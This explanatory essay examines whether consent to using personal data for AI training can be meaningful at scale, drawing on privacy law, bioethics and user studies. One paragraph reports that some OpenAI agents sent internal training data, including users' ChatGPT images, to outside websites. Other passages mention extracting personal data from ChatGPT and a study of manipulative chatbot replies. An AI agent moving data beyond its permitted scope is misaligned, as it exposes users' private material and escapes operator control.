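# Can Meaningful Consent to the Use of Personal Data for AI Training Exist at Scale?

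## How personal data reaches AI training and how people are asked

Consent to AI training is a person's agreement to let developers use information about them to build AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and images, much of which concerns living people. These include their posts, photographs and CVs, and the questions they ask chatbots about a rash or a divorce.

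Such material is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in effect since 2018, defines this as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. The information does not have to include a name. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, their audit of a dataset scraped from the web, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out that a photograph of a face counts, as does part of a CV.

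Privacy law has long dealt with uses of personal data through notice and consent, in which an organisation discloses what it will do with the data and treats a person's agreement, or failure to refuse, as permission. AI training strains this arrangement, partly because of the number of people involved and partly because of what training does with the data.

### What training does with a record

A language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets the weights by having the model predict the next word in a text. ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* gives the usual explanation that vast pools of data help the model predict the most plausible next word.

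Suppose that one page in the collection contains the sentence "Ana Petrov teaches chemistry in Leeds". The training program feeds in the words up to "in" and reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If "Leeds" gets a probability of 0.02, the program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that number, −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. It then calculates, for every weight, which small change would have made the error smaller, and makes the change. Once "Leeds" has risen to 0.03, the error is about 3.5. The program moves on to other text and repeats the procedure across trillions of words. (Real systems work with fragments of words, and with many passages at once.)

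After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on conversations. In one method, people write or select good replies, and developers train the model to produce similar ones. In another, a person or an automated grader scores the model's replies, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Real users' chats are valuable at this stage because they show what people ask and where the model's answers went wrong.

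A company can find a customer's row in its database and correct or delete it without affecting the rest. A trained model has no such row for each person, because training on a sentence about someone changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and countless other sentences change the same weights. When Italy's data protection authority demanded changes to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI gave users a way to have inaccurate information about them erased, but said that correcting it was "technically impossible, as of now" (King and Meinhardt, 2024, *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*).

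Personal data can survive training. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from ChatGPT, including details that identify people, according to work that Hong and colleagues cite. A model may reproduce a fact about a person word for word, garble it, or never produce it, and nobody can find out which by looking the person up in the model. The original text also remains in the developer's datasets for as long as the developer keeps them, and those files can be copied or leaked.

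### Four routes into a model

Developers that ask for permission do so through either opt-in, where they use the data only if the person takes a step to allow it, or opt-out, where they use it unless the person takes a step to stop it. If someone does nothing, the default is to use their data under opt-out but not under opt-in.

Today's text and image generators are trained mostly on data scraped from the public web, and people are hardest to ask when their data is collected this way. Someone uploads a page or picture to a website, and an archiver such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies the web in bulk, stores it. Dataset curators filter the archive into a training collection, which developers download and train on. Hong and colleagues traced this path for DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images with captions, which its curators drew from web snapshots taken between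 2014 and 2022. The researchers estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's CVs.

The archiver, curators and developers who handled those CVs had no account relationship with the people described in them, and often no way to find them. The website's operator might know who uploaded a file, but the uploader may not be the person it describes. For example, a photographer's company can post a portrait for marketing without the sitter's knowledge. A picture uploaded in 2014 also went online before anyone could have described how developers would use it a decade later. A website operator can tell crawlers to stay away, but the people on its pages usually receive no notice.

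Asking people is much easier when the developer owns the platform they post on. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knows its account holders and can write to them before it trains. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), it promised to honour any objection Europeans filed before training of its Llama models began, for that round and later ones. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), it announced that it would train on EU adults' public posts and comments and their questions to its chatbot, and that it would notify people in the app and by email. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta, lists the changes the company made after its review: notices to all users in both years, a longer notice period and an easier objection form. Cole (2026) reports in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that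 under Meta's 2026 terms, people in the EU and UK can still object to certain uses "for now".

Elsewhere the options vary by company. InternetUA's *Ваші фото вже у базах даних* (2026), a Ukrainian round-up of other outlets' reporting that therefore deserves some caution, describes a switch in LinkedIn's settings and an objection form at TikTok. According to the article, Reddit trains no models of its own but supplies data to OpenAI and Google under contract, and gives its users no way to refuse. Even a good form goes to the account holder, and a friend who appears in the holiday photos may have no account.

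Chatbot developers can ask users for consent directly, whether at sign-up, in a pop-up or before an individual chat, because people are typing into the developer's own product. Most developers still rely on an opt-out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from six US companies and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not address the question, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot itself. Anthropic had been the exception until 2025, when it replaced its opt-in rule with an opt-out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). A year later, most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT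 users' images*.

King and colleagues found that developers typically treat business customers differently, excluding their data from training unless the organisation opts in. These companies therefore know how to run an opt-in rule for chats, since they already run one for customers who negotiate contracts.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites, and it identified 53 instances of images that people had put into ChatGPT. The images were in those systems because their owners had not opted out of training, as Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The number is tiny relative to ChatGPT's user base, and the links were unlisted, but few of those users can have expected this when they left the default setting unchanged.

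AI agents are also the newest route by which personal data can reach training. They carry out tasks for a user, such as sorting a mailbox, editing documents or writing software. To do so, they must read the material the user gives them access to, which becomes part of the session alongside the user's own words. How much of this material reaches training is less clear than for ordinary chats. The terms in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) cover sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, on consumer accounts where the user allows training. King and colleagues found that Google may train on uploaded files, that Microsoft excludes their contents, and that Meta says it does not train on people's private messages.

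That last assurance covers only Meta. If the recipient of a message gives another company's agent access to their mailbox, the message can enter a session whose data that company may use. The agent's developer can ask the mailbox's owner for consent when the owner connects it, but has no way to ask the people who wrote to the owner. Letting an agent read email to book a flight is also different from agreeing to have a model trained on that email.

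### Where notice-and-consent comes from

The idea that data given for one purpose should not quietly serve another is older than the internet. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) asked an advisory committee to study computerised records about people. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses and in 1973 published its findings, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a federal code of fair information practice resting on five principles:

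- No system of personal records may exist in secret.
- A person must be able to find out what is in a record and how the organisation uses it.
- A person must be able to prevent information obtained for one purpose from serving another without consent.
- A person must be able to correct a record.
- An organisation that keeps such records must make sure that they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

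Only one of the five principles mentions consent. The others either bind the organisation regardless of what anyone agrees to or give the person a way to check on it. The committee also wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies. It accepted that people might trade some privacy for a service, provided that "both parties to the exchange should participate in setting the terms". Throughout, it assumed that an organisation holds a file on a known individual, who can ask to see it. Of the four routes, platform posts and chats come closest to that situation, while the scraped web hardly fits it.

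The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, expanded these principles to eight in 1980, and they underlie the GDPR. According to King and Meinhardt, an assumption carried over with them. The original drafters assumed that the state has a legitimate need to collect data about its citizens, so they concentrated on fair procedure and said less about whether collection should happen at all.

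American commerce adopted a reduced version of the principles. By 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was describing fair practice online as notice, choice, access and security, but it had no general privacy statute to enforce even those. Websites adopted privacy policies, which are legal notices describing what a company does with data. King and colleagues observe that this puts the burden on consumers, who must investigate a company's practices and decide whether to use the service.

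### Europe and the United States

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds before it uses personal data: consent, necessity for a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests. Consent is the most demanding, since it must be informed, free, specific, expressed by an act and open to withdrawal.

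Legitimate interest is the legal ground that gives organisations the most freedom to use personal data. They can do so without consent if the use is necessary for their own or someone else's interests and the person's rights do not outweigh those interests. Article 21 gives the person a right to object, meaning a right to demand that the use stop. Meta relies on this ground, and its objection form lets people exercise that right. Data about health, religion, politics, sexuality and a few other subjects is special category data, which an organisation can use only if it also meets a further condition, such as explicit consent or the person having deliberately made the information public.

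The United States has no general federal privacy law. California was the first state to pass its own, and King and colleagues count 19 others that have followed. California's law lets businesses collect personal data, but it gives residents the right to know what a business holds, to correct or delete it, and to opt out of its sale or sharing. Businesses need opt-in consent only in narrow cases, such as before selling the data of a child under 16. Adults usually get notice and a chance to opt out.

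The GDPR and the California and Oregon laws differ most in how they treat public material. The GDPR protects personal data wherever it comes from, so a developer that scrapes a public blog post by someone in the EU needs a legal ground if the law covers its activity. California and Oregon exclude "publicly available" information, and Hong and colleagues explain that this exclusion can cover whatever a business reasonably believes the person made public. It does not cover posts that someone restricted to a particular audience. But the Californian author of an open post may have no right to refuse its use, because the statute does not count the post as personal information.

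For ordinary users, the two systems differ less than these rules suggest. A Facebook user in Dublin and a ChatGPT user in Denver both have their data used for training unless they opt out. But in Dublin, the law requires Meta to justify the use and respect a refusal, and a regulator has already made the company redo its notices.

The question of meaningful consent has two parts. The first is whether consent as developers now collect it, through policies, pop-ups and settings that few people seek out, justifies training on personal data. The second is whether any consent system could justify it, even one that an honest developer designed with care, given that some of the people concerned cannot be reached and nobody can look up or simply delete what training does with their data. Someone could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second, in which case the remedy is better notices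 and fairer defaults. If both answers are no, any justification for training on personal data must come from something other than consent.

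## What makes consent meaningful

Consent can turn a wrong into a permitted act. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic" and writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) starts from Hurd's phrase and develops a long attack on consent in privacy law. If consent has this much power, organisations that treat something less than consent as consent gain power they have no right to.

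Consent also covers only a specific act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person who consents agrees to another person's doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to have a mole removed has not agreed to have a toe removed, and cannot agree to the removal of anyone else's mole.

Since the 1970s, most bioethicists have justified consent by appealing to autonomy, meaning people's authority to run their own lives, rather than to protection from harm. Consent does protect people from harm, but that doesn't explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when it would save the patient's life. Nor does it explain why researchers ask for consent to experiments on stored tissue, where nobody's health is at stake. A chat log on a developer's server is more like the tissue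 than the patient. If only harm mattered, a developer could answer every complaint about consent by showing that its training did no damage.

### The five conditions

Bioethicists usually say that valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and must come from someone with the capacity to decide, which a small child lacks however good the notice is. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds a right to withdraw it. Together, these sources require consent to be informed, voluntary, specific, unambiguous and revocable, and to come from someone with capacity.

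Agreement is informed if the person understands what the developer will do with the data, and what might go wrong, well enough to weigh the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires this understanding. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose work in the 1980s shaped the field, see consent as an autonomous authorisation, so a patient who has not understood a treatment has not authorised it. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, writing in 2007, see the consent requirement more as a defence against deceit, coercion and exploitation. On their account, it can be enough for a patient who suspects abuse to have ready access to the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection to this. If a doctor explains a serious risk honestly and clearly but notices that the patient still misunderstands it, the doctor ought to try again, even though nobody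 has deceived or coerced the patient.

An honest, well-organised privacy policy that no user reads might come close to meeting Manson and O'Neill's standard for consent, but it could not meet Faden and Beauchamp's.

Consent is free if the person could have refused without serious consequences. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, rule out consent where refusal brings "detriment", and cast doubt on it where one side has much more power than the other. This is why European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent to an employer's use of data. Solove complains that this doubt is mostly limited to employees, patients and children, although few people deal with a social network on equal terms either. Under Article 7(4), it also matters whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to something the service does not need. Training on chats looks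 like a clear example, since a model can answer a question without the chat later being used for training.

Agreement is specific if it covers the particular use in question, rather than another use or data use in general. The HEW committee's principle on reusing records had the same aim. Medical researchers who ask donors for broad consent to future studies interpret this condition very loosely.

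Consent is withdrawable if the person can later change their mind and make the use stop. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal normally applies only to future use, so the company must stop using the data, but its earlier use remains lawful. Participants in medical research can also leave a study at any point, perhaps because one past decision should not leave a person under somebody else's control.

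The last condition is that the person must express agreement by an act. The leading case concerns a 2013 prize draw on the website of Planet49, an online gaming company. Entrants typed in their names and addresses and then saw two checkboxes. The first was empty, and nobody could enter without ticking it to let sponsors contact them with offers. The second was already ticked, and allowed Planet49 to place cookies, small files that can track browsing, on the entrant's computer for advertising.

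A German consumer federation sued. A higher court in Frankfurt accepted the second box because it thought users would realise they could untick it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a box the company has ticked in advance does not produce valid consent.

The judges' main practical reason was that when a user leaves a pre-ticked box alone, nobody else can tell whether the user agreed, misread the text or never noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to cookies either, because a user can want to enter a lottery without wanting cookies. The judges also held that companies must tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can read them. They did not decide whether consent is free when a company requires it for entry, as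 Planet49 did with the first box, because the German court had not asked that question.

Under *Planet49*, no company can count its EU users' silence as consent, but the ruling does not make every opt-out illegal. A company that relies on legitimate interest, as Meta does for its AI training, is not claiming to have consent, so the ruling on pre-ticked boxes does not decide whether the company's objection form is enough.

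### What people mistake for consent

Notice is the easiest to distinguish from consent, because when a developer announces a new policy, people have not yet replied. Acquiescence means going along with something, often because resistance seems pointless. People may acquiesce in full knowledge of the facts, but they do not authorise a practice by resigning themselves to it. Accepting terms of service looks more like consent because it involves an act, but people do it to get the service, much as Planet49's entrants pressed the button to enter the draw.

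Failure to object is harder to classify, because people sometimes consent by staying silent. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has consented, since both understand the convention, but a patient who is asleep has not.

Defenders of opt-out organ donation speak of "presumed consent" when hospitals take organs from people who never registered an objection. Critics call this a fiction. A more careful version of the claim is that the dead person would have agreed if asked. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about the person, not something the person did. Opt-out donation may have a better defence that does not depend on consent, which is that the benefit to recipients is huge and the harm to the dead is much smaller.

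Surveys have a similar limit. If 70% of respondents said they would not mind AI training on their posts, that would be useful evidence of what people want, and a legislature might act on it. But those respondents would not have authorised any developer to use their posts, and the other 30% would have given no sign of agreement.

A patient can validly consent to having her appendix out without knowing where her appendix is. One common legal standard asks whether the doctor disclosed what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, such as the main risks. Likewise, chatbot users do not need to understand weights or error scores to consent to AI training. They would want to know that employees might read their chats, that a model might repeat parts of them, and that the developer may be unable to remove them from the model afterwards. If consent required understanding how AI works, the same standard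 would rule out consent to most surgery. However, a surgeon can say roughly how often an operation goes wrong, and it is not clear that any developer could give its users a comparable figure.

Suppose two people use a chatbot that trains on conversations by default. One read the announcement, found the switch and left it on because she wants the model to improve. The other has never opened the settings page. The first has arguably consented, in the same way as the patient who lets the nurse approach, and the second has not. The developer's records show the same setting for both, so a low opt-out rate is very weak evidence of how many people have agreed.

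Finally, suppose that a man uploads a photograph of his sister at a wedding. He reads the whole notice and freely ticks a box to allow training. His agreement may meet all five conditions, but it covers only what the developer does to him. Nobody asked his sister, so she has neither agreed nor refused. Relatives can sometimes consent on behalf of a patient who cannot decide, because law or custom gives them that authority, but taking her photograph does not give her brother the authority to consent for her.

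### The argument against notice-and-consent

Critics make many separate complaints about notice-and-consent. Applied to AI training, they add up to this argument:

1. Training on a person's data needs either that person's consent or some other justification.
2. Agreement justifies training only if it is informed, free, specific, expressed by an act and withdrawable.
3. At the scale on which developers work, at least one of these conditions fails for most of the people whose data they use.
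4. So notice-and-consent does not justify training on most people's data.
5. So training on most people's data is either unjustified or justified by something other than consent.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who dislikes them has to find a premise to reject.

Few people will reject premise 1 outright, because "some other justification" covers so many possibilities. Someone might still say that training on one person's sentence is too slight an act to need justifying, since a single sentence barely changes a model. Medical ethics has a similar exception, in that a doctor who notices a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk probably needs no consent to look at it. But training goes well beyond looking, because the developer keeps a copy of the sentence and the model may later reproduce it.

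Premise 2 is more contentious. Several philosophers hold that a researcher who gives people a fair opportunity to understand has done enough, even if some of them do not take it. A patient who ignores a simple explanation can hardly blame the doctor, and a developer with a clear notice could make the same defence. But the patient gets one explanation from one doctor about an operation on her own body, while an internet user gets notices from thousands of organisations. Each notice may be a fair opportunity on its own, but nobody could read and understand them all. This is why Solove writes that express consent "doesn't scale". Scale matters both because developers have to ask very many people and because each person has to answer very many requests.

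Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and it is easier to satisfy than it looks because a single failure is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions held for 80% of people. If the failures were independent, all five conditions would hold for 0.8⁵ of people, or about 33%. Real failures overlap, since someone who never saw a notice will usually have neither understood it nor acted on it. The share would be 80% if the failures overlapped completely, and zero if each fell on a different fifth of the population.

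### Failures that design can cure

A failure of consent is curable if a developer could fix it with a better notice, interface or rule, and structural if it would remain whatever the developer showed users. If every failure is curable, the solution is better consent systems, but data affected by any structural failure needs a different justification or should stay out of training.

Some problems with consent have technically simple fixes. A developer can replace a pre-set switch with a question, so that people consent by making an active choice. It can also ask about training separately from its terms of service and give people who refuse the same product. These changes would probably leave the developer with less data.

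Understanding is more difficult. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested how far design can improve it. They built a learning website for children and asked 293 parents to read its privacy policy and decide whether to accept it. Each parent saw one of six versions, ranging from plain text to highlighted passages, explanatory notes and slides. The parents then took a six-question quiz from memory and needed five correct answers to pass.

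In the best version, parents saw the plain policy and then a slideshow of its key terms, with each slide shown for at least five seconds, and 41.7% of them passed the quiz on their first attempt. In the next best, a highlighted policy split into six timed pages, 30.6% did. Some versions let parents who failed look at the policy again and retake the quiz, and 64.9% of those who retook it improved their score. So design helps, but even with the best version most parents failed at first, and the policy was for a children's website, which is surely easier to explain than AI training.

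In three of the versions, parents could consent whatever their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who had failed did so. But the parents were paid participants playing a role, with little at stake, and the website had just shown them the correct answers, so some may have understood the policy by the time they agreed. Still, the click recorded by the website would not have shown whether a parent understood the policy.

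In the other three versions parents could consent only if they passed. A rule like that gives the developer evidence that people understood what they agreed to. As Ma and colleagues point out, the GDPR requires organisations to prove that a person agreed, but not to verify that the person understood particular terms. The rule also takes time, and the developer loses everyone who fails or gives up.

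### Failures that design cannot cure

A quiz can't help the sister in the wedding photograph, because the developer has no way to give it to her. The same is true of most people whose data is scraped from the web. A developer could reduce the problem by collecting less data, but that wouldn't improve how it asks for consent.

Pistilli and Trevelin, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that the mismatch between consent and generative AI is conceptual as well as practical. They illustrate a "scope problem" with a voice actor who agrees to record for audiobooks but cannot foresee everything a model might make that voice say, including hate speech or a political endorsement. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree to the use of their data help build systems that later restrict their options, such as an algorithm that decides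 whether to lend them money.

Neither argument seems decisive. People validly agree to things whose results they cannot list, and many bioethicists accept consent to trials whose side effects nobody yet knows. The voice actor can also partly protect herself with a contract limiting how the developer may use her voice. As for the autonomy trap, a mortgage also narrows a person's later choices, and nobody thinks this makes it non-consensual.

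Pistilli and Trevelin raise a third, more serious difficulty. People can withdraw their consent, but their data still influences any model already trained on it. If a developer cannot remove that influence, the withdrawal condition is not met, however prominent the "withdraw" button is.

People often consent to irreversible things, such as surgery and tattoos, so the ability to withdraw may not be a moral requirement in every case. A developer that relies on consent under the GDPR must still allow withdrawal, even if people accepted a warning that training is permanent. There is also a moral difference between tattoos and training, since a tattooist has no further hold over the customer, whereas the developer goes on using what it learned from the data.

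### Whether to repair consent or weaken it

Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice-and-consent "in droves". There is much less agreement about what should replace it.

Solove thinks the failures of privacy consent mostly cannot be fixed. Long notices go unread, short ones leave out what matters, and he writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. Stricter consent requirements can make matters worse. Cookie banners produce millions of clicks from people who want the banner to go away, and companies can then cite those clicks as documented agreement and feel entitled to do more with the data.

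Solove argues that consent does not work, but he does not want to abolish it. Without consent, governments would have to decide nearly every use of personal data, including trades that people are happy to make, such as giving up some data for a discount. He calls this problem the consent dilemma.

Solove proposes "murky consent", a middle category between agreement and its absence, which would give an organisation only a weak and revocable licence. The licence would lapse if the organisation broke certain duties, for instance by going against people's reasonable expectations or exposing them to unreasonable risk. He gives AI training as an example. Under many current laws, a company can add training to its privacy notice and most users will go along with it. Under murky consent, the notice would not be enough if users could not reasonably have expected their data to be used for training.

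Solove's proposal is more candid than current law, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI training. If murky consent is valid only when the deal is good for people, the duties seem to provide most of the justification, and clicking to agree adds little. Solove also relies on people always being able to get out by revoking consent, but that may not be possible once a model has been trained on their data.

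In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog argue that digital consent can be sound. They sort its defects into unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent, and argue that consent is most likely to be sound when people face the choice rarely, can vividly picture the possible harm, and have reason to take the decision seriously. Surgery meets all three conditions, which helps explain why informed consent suits medicine.

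AI training does much worse on the three tests. A single chatbot might ask only once, which helps, but the harm is hard to picture and one person's refusal makes no visible difference to the product. A developer could help somewhat by giving concrete examples of what might go wrong. For choices that fall far short of the tests, Richards and Hartzog would rely less on consent and more on rules that make companies worthy of trust.

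Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), who also worked on the experiment with parents, defend consent most directly in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*. They agree that existing privacy consent is an illusion and object to tolerating it in a murky form. They argue that the law should recognise consent only where a person intends to agree and understands the terms that matter, and that whoever wants the consent should have to produce the evidence. Quizzes could provide this evidence, as companies already make staff pass them in online ethics training. This "demonstrably informed consent" is the best hope for people a developer can reach, provided the developer seldom asks for it. If thousands of organisations each set a quiz, people would run out of patience.

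Even severe critics of consent share the concern for autonomy behind this proposal. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) doubt that consent still fills its role in American law, yet they call it indispensable to any liberal legal order that values self-directed lives. Solove also holds that respecting autonomy means leaving people some room to make bad choices.

That respect matters most for refusals, which do not have to meet the same conditions as agreements. If a patient turns down a safe operation because of a misunderstanding that there is no time to correct, his refusal is uninformed, but doctors still may not operate on him. Similarly, a developer should respect the choice of a user who switches off training because of a garbled rumour about AI. One can therefore consistently believe both that hardly anyone's click justifies training and that developers must give people a way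 to say no.

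## Whether people can be informed about training

Most developers explain AI training in their privacy policies, which take time to read. In 2008, privacy researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading the policy of every website a person visits would take hundreds of hours a year. They multiplied minutes per policy by the number of services and the number of people, so anyone can redo the calculation with newer numbers. King and colleagues still cite their estimate.

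Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of companies that offer language models. OpenAI's averaged 2,797 words, Anthropic's 3,768 and xAI's 5,646. At 250 words a minute, a fair speed for ordinary prose, policies of those lengths take about 11, 15 and 23 minutes to read. Someone who uses all three companies' chatbots would need about 49 minutes to read all three policies.

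Tao and colleagues found such policies about 54% longer than those for ordinary software, so an ordinary policy should take around nine minutes to read. At that rate, a person could read more than 1,300 ordinary policies in 200 hours. The 2008 estimate is so large because it counts every website someone visits in a year. Reading the policies of fifty services that a person relies on would take seven and a half hours.

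OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each spent 11 minutes reading the policy, they would spend about 220 million hours in total, or more than 100,000 working years. That total has little bearing on consent, because each user would spend only 11 minutes, which is not long for someone who may type their medical history into the product. Reading time is a strong objection to a system in which every organisation issues its own notice, but a weak objection to any particular chatbot's notice.

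Those minutes of reading do not give people much understanding, however. Tao and colleagues judged the policies vague and written for college-level readers. The policies also keep changing. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months, and most of the edits they catalogued across all the companies were additions.

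### What developers leave out

King and colleagues looked for the answers roughly as a patient reader would have to. For each of their six companies, they started from the main privacy policy and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened accounts and collected whatever they could reach from the sign-up screens, chat window and settings. This gave them 28 documents, current in May 2025. They coded these by hand against principles from California's privacy law, with some additions from the GDPR and new categories for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

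Understanding OpenAI's practices alone required reading six documents. Nearly every company described some of its practices only in help pages or product notices. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to these secondary pages. A user who read everything in January could therefore have outdated information by March without knowing it.

The documents cover only part of what a user deciding about training would want to know. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review chats. Meta's documents were unclear on this point, although contractors had told reporters that they read identifiable conversations while working on its AI. Anthropic explained that it trains its models not to repeat personal data they may have picked up. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training, and no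 company explained when it separates stored chats from the user's identity.

Developers explain least about whether they can remove chats from a model after training on them. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, concluded that no popular chatbot's interface, policy or help pages adequately explain that a model can memorise chats, or how this affects deleting them.

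King and colleagues could examine only what companies disclose. A developer may strip personal details from chats without saying so, and would then protect users better than its notice suggests. But users deciding whether to agree have only the notice to go on.

Little has improved since then. Anthropic, which switched to an opt-out, now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for thirty days otherwise. A California law due to take effect in 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but King and colleagues expected little from it because the summaries are high-level and the law is hard to enforce. People cannot learn from such a summary whether a model has trained on their chats.

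A developer could fill all of these gaps with a single page of explanation, linked from the chat window.

### What users believe

Many regular chatbot users do not know that training happens at all. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Over 90% of these users used ChatGPT, which trained on chats by default. Of the 906, 53.8% did not know that developers could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that developers did not. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out.

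Malki and colleagues found greater awareness in a survey of 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 75.8% had already heard of companies training on users' chats. The gap may come partly from the questions. Some people in the pilot did not know what model training was, so the researchers defined it at the start of the main survey. Respondents may also have had something vaguer in mind, such as a company using data to improve its app.

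Malki and colleagues found that this awareness was limited when they asked about details. Only 28.9% knew that they could opt out of training, and 7.1%, or 15 people, had done so. The way developers have offered the choice may partly explain this. In 2023, opting out through ChatGPT's settings also turned off the user's chat history, and no participant in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found the separate form that let people opt out and keep their history.

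Malki and colleagues then showed their respondents a mock settings screen and asked what switching off training would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought that it would change nothing. About 43% expected that deleting their chats would clear learned patterns from the model within days, and 46% expected this from deleting their account. In fact, deleting chats or an account does not change a model that the developer has already trained.

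These mistakes matter more than ignorance of how training works. Someone who thinks they can undo training later has misunderstood one of the main risks and has less reason to refuse now, which benefits the developer.

A defender of current practice can reasonably reply that people do not much mind. In the same survey, 73.9% of respondents were slightly or not at all concerned about companies training on chats. If users would agree anyway, their confusion about the details may not matter.

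But the same people were much more worried about what training can lead to. Only 9% were quite or very concerned about training itself, while 42% were that concerned about a skilled user forcing a chatbot to output other people's personal data and chats. Training on chats is one of the things that makes this possible, so people who worry about it but not about training have probably not understood training. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, also report a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour among 300 US ChatGPT users, so inaction is not good evidence that people are unconcerned.

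Malki and colleagues' sample was small and recruited online, and more than 70% of it had finished higher education. If that biases the results, the wider public probably understands less than the participants did.

People may also trust the wrong control to keep their data out of training. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to use one. Deletion controls raised it most. A training opt-out had less effect, and participants found it hard to see how one would work, although it is the more direct way to keep chats out of future models. Participants were rating descriptions of an imaginary chatbot, and many doubted that any control would work as promised, so some may have trusted deletion less than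 their ratings suggest.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people aged 18 to 29 compared pairs of chatbot replies, and one reply in each pair contained something manipulative or deceptive. Only 15 (44%) objected to the reply that illustrated opaque training sources, the lowest rate of the eleven scenarios. This often-quoted figure comes from a scenario in which a chatbot summarised a paywalled article. It shows that young, frequent users often do not ask where a model got its material, but it does not measure whether they know that their own chats may be part of it.

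Better timing might help. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built a copy of ChatGPT and gave ten computer science students ordinary tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The students weren't told the study was about privacy. In the first session, the copy worked much like the real product, and nobody touched the training setting. In the second, a panel with a shortcut to the setting appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses. Four students opted out.

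Another student said they would opt out but stayed in after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's own. OpenAI labels the real setting "Improve the model for everyone", and the sentence beneath it describes only benefits. It is hard to tell whether the student became better informed or was only persuaded.

All ten used the plain version first, so the change may partly reflect practice. A study of ten students also can't establish how many users in general would opt out. But if future programmers don't look for the setting, few other people are likely to. A developer could fix this problem by asking people just before they share something.

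### Uses that nobody can list

Even if a developer shows users one clear page at the right moment and they understand every word, the page still has to say how the developer will use their conversations, and consent has to be specific to that use.

Developers currently describe the purposes for which they use personal data very broadly. Amazon told users of its Nova chatbot that it may use their content to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Under the GDPR's recitals, a company that relies on consent needs it for each purpose, but this wording combines answering a question today with building a different product next year. Amazon could easily list these purposes separately, but the second would still not specify what the resulting models are for.

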